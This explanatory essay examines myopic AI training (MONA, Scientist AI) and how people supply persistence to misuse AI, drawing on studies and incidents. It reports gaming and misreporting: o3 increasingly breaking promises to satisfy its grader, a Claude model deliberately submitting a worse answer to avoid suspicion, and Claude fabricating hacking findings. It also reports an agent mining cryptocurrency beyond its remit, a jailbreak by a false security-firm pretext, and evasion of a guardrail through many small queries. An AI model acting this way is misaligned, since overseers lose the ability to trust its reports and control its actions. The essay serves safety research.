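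Developers might accidentally lengthen the episode. Companies have good reason to train AIs on their real work, because this reveals faults that artificial exercises don't. If the training signal estimates how much each action contributed to the success of the whole deployment, the AI may come to treat the whole deployment as its episode. It would then have a reason to coordinate actions that it previously treated as separate.

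MONA favours an AI that cares at each step only about the credit for that step. Redwood Research considers it nearly impossible to take over the world with one action. But an AI could do so through a series of actions if at each step it expected to be repaid at a later one. Once the AI controlled its own reward system, repaying the earlier steps would require almost no sacrifice. In theory, reinforcement learning discourages an AI from keeping such bargains, because the earlier steps have already helped by the time repayment is due. Mallen still sees a risk, since even a slight inclination to keep bargains that require so little would be enough.

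### Motives that change during use

Tests before release show, at best, what an AI wants at that time. Redwood Research argues that short-sighted motives may be especially likely to be replaced by long-range ones during deployment. Suppose a company runs thousands of copies of an AI that wants only a high reward for its current task. One copy receives an unusually ambitious assignment, or hides a mistake and then has to hide the concealment. Another finds strong evidence that it is no longer being trained, so that "reward" no longer refers to anything, and starts to consider what to pursue instead. If any copy arrives at a long-range goal, it has a reason to spread it to the others, for example through shared memory files or code, while copies that care only about the present task have much less reason to preserve their motives.

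Mallen calls the analysis speculative. It does not require long-range goals to be common, because one copy with such goals might be enough to start the spread. In a milder precedent from 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Mallen gives this as a case of a stray character trait spreading from one output to others. It shows that a trait can spread during use, although nothing in it suggests a long-range plan. Continued training might slow such drift by penalising copies that neglect their tasks, but a copy could do its tasks well and wait for occasional opportunities.

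An AI that wants reward now has little reason to wait for a better moment, so it is likely to misbehave early and visibly, which is a safety advantage over a patient deceiver. But developers who respond by training against every fault they notice may turn it into an AI that hides its faults better, or one that cares above all about remaining in use. Redwood Research treats this as a central route to danger, in which people remove the warning signs they see and mistake their absence for success.

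### Work that only looks good

A myopic AI can contribute to a catastrophe without planning one. If it cares only about its score, it has a reason to do well wherever someone might check its work, but no reason to make an effort elsewhere. Mallen calls the result "Potemkin work" and suggests that it may be the biggest drawback of such motives.

The difficulty of checking an AI's work matters most in AI safety research, which companies increasingly hand over to AI. An engineer can check whether a change makes a model faster or raises its benchmark score. Checking an argument that a future model will be safe is much harder, and a persuasive but wrong argument may earn the same reward as a sound one. AI could then speed up the development of powerful systems much more than it speeds up work on making them safe. Redwood Research notes that poor work does not prove bad motives, because an AI might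 simply lack the skill for tasks on which it received little useful feedback.

MONA offers little protection when the overseer cannot check a report's conclusions, because a convincing but wrong report is likely to win approval. This is single-step reward hacking, and the error may not come to light for years.

### Measuring how far a model follows its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that training can produce motives of this kind. Researchers from the evaluation group Apollo Research and from OpenAI studied successive stages of one reinforcement-learning run that aimed to improve the abilities of OpenAI's o3 model and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model did what it believed its developers wanted or what it believed its *grader*, the automatic process that scores its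 work, would reward.

What the grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership wants usually coincide, so the researchers separated them. They trained two copies of the model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although they could not finish without it. The difference in how often the two copies broke the promise shows how much the belief about the grader mattered.

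Late in the run, the model broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Earlier in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, reports a similar pattern in a second test, where the model was worse off if it refused to falsify reports to a regulator.

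The researchers also used harmless differences in coding style, such as two ways of writing a loop. On average across 14 evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers as the run went on. Its choices between other parties changed much less, which suggests that it had not simply become more obedient to authority. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a different model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on tests. The average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points in the ordinary version of that model and 86 in the version that cheated.

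These results make it more plausible that reinforcement learning can teach a model to care about its score, and that such a model will break a promise within a single task. They do not show that the model was myopic. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to avoid retraining and gain influence later. Only the first motive is myopic, and the test cannot distinguish the two.

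Individual cases are just as hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report about a version of its Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious. A model with long-range plans might do this to avoid detection, but so might a model trying only to keep its score on that task.

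The experiment also did not test myopic training, because the o3 run did not use MONA. It followed one family of models, and the researchers caution that a model may seek reward in some settings and not in others. MONA might have weakened the incentive to prepare a deception several steps ahead, but it would still have rewarded the model for satisfying whoever scored each step, and the model's tendency to do that grew during the run.

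### Pathways compared

Relative to ordinary training of an equally capable system, a myopic design has these effects on the main routes to misalignment:

| Pathway to harm | Effect of myopic design | Conditions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding aims in training in order to pursue them after release | Removed | Holds only if the AI really has a myopic objective, knows its situation and ignores what its choice implies about its copies |
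| Training rewards a hack that takes several steps | Removed | Holds if the approval ignores outcomes and the optimisation covers only one step |
| The same hack when approval depends on outcomes | Reduced at best | The agent can steer whoever completes the task; approval that copies the final result gives no protection |
| The AI acquires a long-range goal despite myopic training | Reduced | Training gives such a goal no direct reward but may not penalise it either |
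| A myopic AI acts patiently because of its copies or its uncertainty | Reduced | Depends on how the AI reasons and what it believes about its situation |
| Seizing power within the episode | Reduced | The protection weakens as the episode grows longer |
| Short-sighted motives become long-range during use | Unaffected | Training for myopia does not keep the motive stable afterwards |
| Reward hacking within one step | Unaffected | The reward arrives at once |
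| Work that looks good but is not | Unaffected | The overseer still rewards appearances wherever checking is hard |

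## How a human user supplies the goal and the persistence

A myopic AI has no reason of its own to carry a project past the end of the current episode. A person who wants the project finished can use the AI for one step after another. Together, they can behave much like a single agent with a long-term goal, although only the person has that goal.

### Writing a book with a myopic AI

Suppose a historian wants to write a twelve-chapter history of a canal with help from an AI whose objective is to give a good answer to the current request. Each request is a separate episode, and the AI remembers nothing from earlier ones.

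The historian asks for five possible structures, picks one and saves it in a file. She sends the AI the outline and her archive notes to get a draft of the first chapter. She corrects the draft and adds a summary of it to the file, which she includes with later requests. In April she finds a letter showing that the canal opened two years later than she had thought. She asks the AI which parts of the outline depend on the opening date. It names three chapters, and she sends them back one at a time for revision. At 30 requests per chapter, the book takes 360 episodes.

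Finishing the book was never the AI's goal. If the historian had given up after chapter seven, the AI would have lost no reward, because it had already received its reward for each draft. To answer well, it still had to consider the whole book and work out which chapters depended on the date. The historian kept the goal in mind, remembered the progress so far and chose what to do next. When the letter upset the plan, the pair adjusted and kept working towards the same goal, as one would expect of a long-term agent.

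In the 2025 proposal for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", meaning the actions a system can take. They argue that an AI needs all three to cause the disasters they fear, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control of it. In the book project, the AI contributes much of the intelligence. The historian contributes the long-term goal and most of the affordances, since she visits the archive and signs the publishing contract. Together they have all three parts of agency, though the AI alone does not.

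A human and a myopic AI working together can be clumsier than one capable agent. The AI knows only what the request contains, so it cannot notice that chapter nine contradicts chapter three unless the historian sends both. She also has to recognise a good draft, and she may lose interest. A fraudster using the AI to plan a year-long swindle would face the same limits, but would get the same help with each step unless something made the AI refuse.

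### Replacing the person with a program

Much of the historian's part is routine enough for a short program to do, as in the loop that turns Scientist AI into an agent. The program stores the goal and a log of results, and sends both to the AI with each request for the next action.

LawZero, the research organisation developing Scientist AI, uses the term "explicit agency" for an arrangement like this, in which someone runs a model in a loop that keeps prompting it to act until the task is done. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* contrasts this with "implicit agency", meaning drives that a model picks up in training without anyone designing them. As a possible example, it cites a report by Alibaba researchers that one of their AI agents had opened a connection to an outside computer and was using company processors to mine cryptocurrency. Myopic design can remove some implicit drives, but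 it does not stop anyone from running the model in a loop.

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a test in which pressing a button gains 1 point now and loses 10 in the next episode. Suppose an AI's only objective is to answer the present question correctly, and a program with the goal "get as many points as possible in total" queries it in a loop and follows its answers. Pressing is worth −9 in total and not pressing is worth 0, so the AI correctly answers that the program should leave the button alone, and the program does so. The AI's objective is still myopic, but the whole system is not, because it gives up 1 point now to avoid losing 10 later. A developer who tested only the AI would miss the system's non-myopic behavior.

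A loop can also bring back dangers that myopia removes from the AI itself. Aims such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any long-term goal. Bengio and colleagues warn that these aims could re-emerge when someone asks a goalless AI for a plan, because the plans most likely to succeed may include them. Suppose the historian runs a program with the goal of getting her book published whatever happens. The AI might correctly answer that the plan is more likely to succeed if she cannot cancel it. If the program then locked her out of her own account, that would be a kind of misalignment, even though the AI had no long-term goal and the historian meant no harm.

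With explicit agency, the person who built the loop can read the written goal, but this offers little protection if that person intends harm. The company that runs the AI may see only a series of separate requests.

### Misuse of Scientist AI

LawZero bases Scientist AI on the principle that understanding the world can be separated from having preferences about how it should turn out. If the AI has no such preferences, its users' preferences determine what they do with its understanding.

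Bengio and colleagues, who designed Scientist AI, wrote in 2025 that bad actors might turn it into an agent without guardrails for military or economic purposes, which could end in a loss of human control. Scientist AI has no memory between queries, and two identical queries should give the same result. But a program that queries it in a loop can supply the missing memory.

*AI Safety* (2026) also separates a predictor without goals from a "scaffold", the surrounding software that receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions. In its example, the scaffold proposes installing a software patch, and a separate layer compares the predicted consequences with safety thresholds before allowing the installation. A criminal who obtained the predictor could write a scaffold without that layer.

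*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for the design's safety. It argues that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm by consistently underestimating danger. The argument excludes deliberate misuse of an honest predictor, and it does not cover the safety of agents that people build around one. LawZero repeated the exclusion of misuse when it announced the work.

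Scientist AI's defence against misuse is therefore mainly its guardrail, the check that can block an answer. In the 2026 version, the guardrail estimates how much releasing an answer would increase the odds of a specified harm. If p is the probability of the harm when the system withholds the answer and q is the probability when it releases it, the guardrail blocks the answer if

ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(p / (1 − p)) ≥ α

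where ln is the natural logarithm and α is a threshold that the designers choose.

A patient user could get around such a rule by asking many questions. Suppose α is 0.05 and an answer raises the odds of harm by 5%. The left-hand side is then about 0.049, so the guardrail releases the answer. If 60 answers each raise the odds by a further 5%, the odds end up almost 19 times as high. A harm's probability would rise from 0.1% to about 1.8%, even though every answer passed the check.

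Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that many individually acceptable answers could add up to a larger effect. They suggest dividing a total risk allowance among the answers, but leave several ways of managing it to future work. The guardrail would also need access to the user's earlier requests, which their definition makes optional. Checking each request separately is poorly suited to a user whose plan spans hundreds of requests.

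People also have to specify the harm the guardrail should prevent, so an operator who wanted that harm could specify a different one or remove the guardrail. The 2025 proposal therefore states that technical measures alone cannot deal with misuse, and calls for security around the system as well as laws and international treaties.

### A malicious overseer in MONA's formula

MONA also has a person supply the foresight. At each step, the agent maximises the sum of an immediate reward, rᴵ, and the overseer's approval, rᴬ. Farquhar and colleagues write about overseers who are trying to prevent bad behaviour. But the formula places no condition on what the overseer wants, so a malicious overseer could use it just as well.

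Suppose an agent is learning to write emails to hospital staff and has two drafts to choose from. One warns staff about a fake login page, and the other pretends to come from the hospital's IT department and asks staff for their passwords. Both are well written, so each earns an immediate reward of 0.2. The table shows how two overseers might score them.

| Overseer | Total for the warning | Total for the fake request | Draft the agent learns to write |
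|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's security manager | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 | 0.2 + 0.0 = 0.2 | The warning |
| Extortionist | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 | The fake request |

The theorem that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards holds whether the overseer approves of good plans or bad ones. The proof depends on which variables affect which others in the causal diagram, and those connections are the same in both cases. An extortionist's agent, for example, has no incentive to make a hospital pay a ransom. It writes the email that earns the most approval, and the extortionist uses that email to pursue the ransom.

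MONA might even make the agent more reliable for the extortionist. If ordinary training rewarded an agent for each ransom recorded in a ledger, the agent might learn to falsify the ledger over several steps. MONA removes the incentive to do that. The extortionist would get a system that faithfully carries out a malicious plan, but only to the extent that the extortionist can judge which steps will help.

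Approval is part of training, so this applies to people who train a model or retrain a copy of one. Someone who only types requests into a finished chatbot cannot set the approval used to train it, and the developer may have trained it to refuse. That user still influences a project by choosing which answers to act on, as the historian did.

### The drug-discovery experiment

Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to search for new medicines, showed how easily people can redirect a system that has no long-term goal. The organisers of an arms-control conference in Switzerland invited the company to speak about how others might misuse such technology. Its researchers had spent decades using computers to improve health and had never considered the question, according to *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an account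 from King's College London, the university of one of the co-authors.

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi et al., 2022) describes an experiment with a company's software that proposed new molecules and normally marked them down if it predicted that they would be toxic. The researchers reversed this, so that predicted toxicity raised a molecule's score. Within hours, the software had generated about 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new compounds with even higher predicted toxicity. The researchers made none of them and published the result as a warning.

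*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer methods for designing cancer drugs, points out that the experiment showed how little people had to change to turn a tool for designing medicines towards a harmful goal. The review also notes that the experiment did not show that the new molecules were as toxic as the software predicted, because nobody synthesised or tested them.

The software had no goal of making a weapon or of seeing its proposals used. A person who wanted a weapon would have had to choose a candidate, work out how to make it, obtain materials and avoid arrest, all of which take persistence. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how much closer such a person would have come to succeeding, which is better measured by trials that compare people with and without AI help. But making the software myopic would not have prevented the change, because the researchers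 altered what it scored highly, not how far ahead it looked.

The researchers recommended letting outsiders use such models through a controlled interface and sharing the code and data only on request. They also proposed a hotline for reporting people who were developing toxic molecules for anything other than treatment. Both measures concern who uses the software and for what.

### The bad principal problem

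The researchers in the drug-discovery experiment controlled the software and only pretended to want something harmful. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) consider people in control who really do want to misuse an AI. Making the AI more aligned with such people helps them do harm, which the paper calls the "bad principal problem".

One example is a totalitarian government that uses AI for mass surveillance. Better alignment makes the AI more useful to the government. It also makes the AI less likely to cause an accident that hurts the government, which then has less reason to hold back.

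Guest and colleagues define alignment as the extent to which an AI acts as its developer intended, so the principal in their account is usually the developer. If a user asks a chatbot for help with a bioweapon and the developer forbids such help, there is no bad-principal problem. Better alignment with the developer makes the chatbot more likely to refuse.

An early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 illustrates the difference. OpenAI had trained it to be as helpful as possible to users, but had not yet trained it to avoid harm. A tester played the part of a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, and the model suggested assassinating leading AI researchers, whom it named. It was serving the user's stated goal in a way the developer did not want. (OpenAI never planned to release that version.)

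A criminal who cannot get help from the developer's version may try to get a copy that follows their instructions instead. This is much easier for someone who has the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Guest and colleagues reported in 2023 that most of a language model's safety features could be removed with only hundreds of dollars and ordinary consumer computers. They therefore recommend stronger security around the weights of powerful models and limits on publishing them. Developers can still let the public use a model through a website, although users sometimes find ways around the restrictions there.

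They also propose denying likely wrongdoers the licences and large computing clusters needed to build powerful models, punishing misuse under criminal law, and making society harder to attack, for example by fixing weaknesses in software. All of these measures would be just as necessary if every AI were myopic, because a myopic objective does not determine who directs the AI or what that person wants.

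Some principals might not want a myopic system, and a safe design offers no protection from a developer who chooses not to use it. Bengio and colleagues describe several reasons why people might deliberately release an AI that tries to preserve itself. Some might not understand how dangerous it is, or might think the profit worth the risk. Others might want to cause damage, or believe that more intelligent machines ought to replace humanity. Well-meaning people might also give an AI a drive to survive because they want a more human-like companion.

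Bengio and colleagues think regulations and treaties could make such a release less likely but could not rule it out. They therefore leave open the possibility that humanity will one day need its own superintelligent agent for defence, if one can be built safely.

### Acting on an answer without checking it

The same division of labour can also cause harm when the person has no harmful goal. A myopic AI's objective ends once it has given its answer, so it has no reason to find out later whether the answer was wrong. Checking is therefore part of the persistence the person must supply.

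Suppose the historian asks when a bridge over the canal opened, and the AI gives a confident but wrong date. If she prints it, her book will contain an error. If an engineer asks how much weight the bridge can carry and acts on a wrong answer without checking it, the bridge might collapse. In both cases, a person acts on the answer because they trust it, and they trust it because it sounds competent.

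Small error rates matter more in long projects. If each answer is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that 100 answers are all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In a program loop, an early error may also enter the log, where later steps build on it as if it were correct.

The US Department of Energy tells scientists to treat an AI's citations, code, equations and conclusions as unverified. For work with important consequences, it advises comparing the results with a trusted reference or with work done without AI. These checks take time, and people are likely to skip them more often as answers become more reliable, even if the remaining errors are serious.

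The line between careless use and misuse depends on what the person intends. Guest and colleagues note that one could reasonably define misuse to include use by principals who try to act ethically and legally but are mistaken about how to do so. A government might sincerely believe that a policy will help people, use an obedient AI to enforce it everywhere, and cause great harm that nobody intended, even though the AI served the government's goal at every step.

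## What trials and incidents show about harmful human use of AI

The historian writing about the canal supplied all of her project's persistence. She set the goal, kept track of progress and chose what to do next. In real cases, people and AI systems divide this work in different ways. This matters because a myopic objective can remove only the persistence that comes from an AI's own motives.

### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

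The drug-discovery software proposed dangerous molecules, but nobody tried to make them. To learn how much AI helps with practical work, researchers measure *uplift*, which is how much more a person achieves with an AI than with the other tools available. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured uplift in a real laboratory, using tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus.

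Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the safety filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. All participants received four hours of training in how to use language models, but none in the laboratory work. They had to find their own methods and choose their own materials, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

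The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

The secondary results lean slightly towards the AI group, which had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, a routine laboratory skill, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and a larger share of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

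After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore reduce the chance of success by about a quarter or more than double it.

The participants kept the work going themselves, tracking several tasks at once over many days, and 128 of the 153 came to at least 35 sessions. The AI answered their questions, an average of 23 a day for each person. In the task that most needed specialised analysis, the models frequently gave wrong answers, and people with AI asked for the correct materials no more often than people without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

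Carlsmith describes a person using a myopic AI to reach a distant goal, which works only if the person can recognise good next steps. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may know too little to spot a wrong answer, whereas experts can spot errors and know what to ask next. If that is right, a malicious expert would gain more from the same models than these students did.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit from AI. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but far fewer did. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference.

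Other features of the trial make its results hard to apply to a real attempt, since some made the work easier and others made it harder. The researchers provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, which a criminal would have to obtain, and simplified some tasks. But the participants could not work on the tasks outside the sessions or ask anyone for help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, especially as models improve.

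*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers work done at a computer. Ten novices without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks, typically one each. This design can measure help with knowledge and analysis but not with manual work, and someone who does a single task contributes little sustained effort. Both studies date from February 2026, so neither can show how much the far stronger models of late 2026 would help a novice.

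### Propaganda campaigns that ran for months

In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts that Russian and Iranian operators had used for propaganda. These operators had experience, and organisations supported them.

The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). They recruited local people to do its research, apparently without telling them who was in charge, and much of what the centre published seems to have been those employees' own work. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

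But they used the chatbot mostly to write reports to their superiors and only a little to fake material, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In one report, the operators described impersonating a Peruvian education authority and persuading schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After Polish news covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. OpenAI called this the widest-reaching influence operation it had come across.

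The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered their articles to small and medium-sized publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 of the articles in about a dozen outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles, draft the messages to editors and produce batches of social media comments. The comments attracted little attention, but one outlet that ran the articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

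Throughout both campaigns, people kept track of the goal and decided what to do next. Both sets of operators recorded their progress in internal reports, which they used ChatGPT to draft. Each request to ChatGPT was for a short piece of writing. People had to manage the employees in Latin America and keep up seven false identities for more than a year.

Observers disagree about how much the AI added. OpenAI thinks the campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and used AI to make parts of the work easier. It compared the fake research centre to a 2020 Russian operation, before ChatGPT existed, that posed as an independent news outlet. In August 2026 OpenAI had also found Russian accounts promoting a self-described community of experts, according to its report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

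Darren Linvill, who studies online propaganda at Clemson University, agrees that the Russians were looking for a shortcut but thinks the Iranians gained more than that. He told NPR that AI gave the Iranians language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which would have been much harder for such an operation a few years ago. On either view, people kept the operations going and used AI for its writing skill.

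The evidence is limited because OpenAI can describe only the campaigns it catches, and more careful operators may use AI differently. It also comes partly from the operators' own reports, in which the Russian operators took credit for events they had not caused. Linvill pointed out that writing those reports with ChatGPT helped get them caught.

### An espionage campaign in which the AI did most of the work

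A group of hackers delegated much more of the work to AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that they broke into a handful.

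Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself and people did the rest. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. At its busiest, the AI made several requests per second, far faster than a person could type them.

People still chose the targets, made the final decisions about which data to steal, and approved each major escalation, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. The percentages measure how much work each side did, not who kept the campaign directed at its goal. If the operators had lost interest, the attack on a given target would presumably have stopped the next time it needed their approval.

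Much of the memory was in ordinary software. The hackers had built a program around Claude that divided an attack into small tasks, recorded its progress and combined the results from many sessions. Claude also wrote detailed notes, which let the operators resume after an interruption or hand the work to someone else. These notes did the same job as the historian's file. Anthropic says in one passage that the program maintained the state of the attack, and in another that Claude maintained context over several days. Both can be true if the program stored what Claude wrote and gave it back to Claude later.

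The AI mostly chose what to do next within each stage. It decided which leads to follow and sorted stolen information by value. This differs from the influence campaigns and from an earlier AI-assisted intrusion that Anthropic reported in 2025, which people directed much more closely.

Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude had its own goal of making the campaign succeed. Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful work, but the operators bypassed that training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing defences. Each small task looked legitimate by itself. The sustained pattern of activity eventually exposed the operation, though checking requests one at a time would probably have missed it.

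Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. The operators therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A myopic objective would not fix them, because a false report of success can earn immediate approval.

Anthropic is the only source for most of these details. It can see only how the hackers used Claude, so it may have missed human work done elsewhere. It bases the 80 to 90% figure on the speed, volume and pattern of requests but doesn't show the calculation.

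### A simulated attack with no human help

By December 2026, AI no longer needed the approvals either, at least in a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

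Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth. Twelve successes do not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra never fails, because a model that succeeded 80% of the time would still have about a 7% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

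The test was harder than earlier ones in some ways and easier than a real attack in others. The network had strong security controls, and the institute had not planted a way in, so the models had to find one. But nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so the result shows what the models can do for someone who has removed or evaded those safeguards, not for an ordinary customer. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run was $168.

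Progress had been fast. In April the AI Security Institute had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier simulation, with 32 steps on a small, weakly defended network. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

The number of steps a model completes depends partly on its skill at each step and partly on whether it can keep going when something fails. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, includes tests in which a model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end, planning, adapting and recovering from failures. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of cases on average, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 27%. In a different set of tests, which uses real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%. Neither model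 solved any in the highest category.

In the institute's exercise, the testers set the goal, and the AI worked towards it for hours, remembering what it had learned and choosing each step. A criminal using such a system would have to supply a target and a way round the safeguards, but would need little of the patience that a long intrusion used to require. Constantin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

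### The Minab school strike

People can also cause great harm with AI without intending it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the town of Minab. Iranian officials said at least 165 civilians were killed, most of them children (Lonsdorf, 2026). American journalists later reported that between 120 and 123 children were killed.

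An American official told Lonsdorf in March that a preliminary Pentagon assessment had found the United States at fault. The New York Times (2026) reports that the site had once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards navy and that the US military relied on outdated information about it. An intelligence analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, the two central failures investigators found were that the people who needed the analyst's note never saw it and that the military's computer systems did not share information with one another.

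The role of AI is disputed. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield, and generated possible courses of action for the units that would carry out a strike. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Maven included Anthropic's Claude and that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That averages one every 86 seconds, although many people could have reviewed them in parallel.

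Early reporting cleared the AI of blame for this target. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who attributed the error to people, and said the initial speculation about AI had been wrong. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive part in choosing the target. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this one.

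In September, however, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review said over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with faulty intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, relays the findings under a headline that puts more weight on AI than the findings do. The magazine Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

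These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Over-relying on a system is something people do, so "humans are to blame" and "the military relied too much on AI" can both be true. It is still unclear whether analysts working without Maven would have looked at newer images and noticed the school. The Pentagon's findings might settle that, but the Pentagon had not formally released them by July, when Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack. Newsweek reported in late November that they were still unpublished.

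If Bloomberg's sources are right, this was careless use. The military meant to destroy a naval target, and no account suggests that hitting a school was the goal of any person or AI. The military supplied the goal and pursued it, but the analyst's 2019 warning did not reach the people approving targets seven years later.

### Whether myopia or a shorter horizon would have changed the outcome

Nobody has established whether the models in these cases had myopic objectives. The answers in the table are judgements based on how people and AI divided the work. Each answer compares the actual case with a hypothetical one in which the same AI had a goal that ended with the episode, or could do only short tasks.

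| Case | Who supplied the persistence | Effect of a myopic objective | Effect of short-horizon competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology trial | The participants | None | Little or none |
| Russian and Iranian influence campaigns | The operators and their organisations | None | Little or none |
| Espionage campaign | People held the goal; software and the AI kept the record; the AI chose most steps | Probably none | A slower campaign with fewer targets |
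| Simulated network attack | The AI, after testers set the goal | None if the episode is the whole run | The AI would probably have failed without human help |
| Minab school strike | The military | None | Probably none |

The biology trial and the influence campaigns are the easiest to judge. People asked for an explanation, an article or a report, and the AI's task ended when it delivered one. An AI with no goals beyond that answer would have given the same help, and so would an AI that could do only short tasks.

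The danger at Minab came from how quickly the military could approve targets based on old information. A myopic AI could presumably produce a long list of targets, because assessing each one is a short task. It would have had no reason to check later whether a listed building had become a school. A system with long-range goals might not have checked either, unless its goals included avoiding such errors.

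In the espionage campaign, the hackers needed an AI that could work usefully for hours between approvals. With one that lost track after ten minutes, they would have had to make many more decisions themselves, and probably could not have attacked about 30 organisations with so little effort. They might have made up some of the difference by improving their program, which already split the work into small tasks, and a well-funded state group could also have hired more people. But an AI with a myopic objective would have suited the program well, because the program did not need the AI to optimise for anything that happened after each task.

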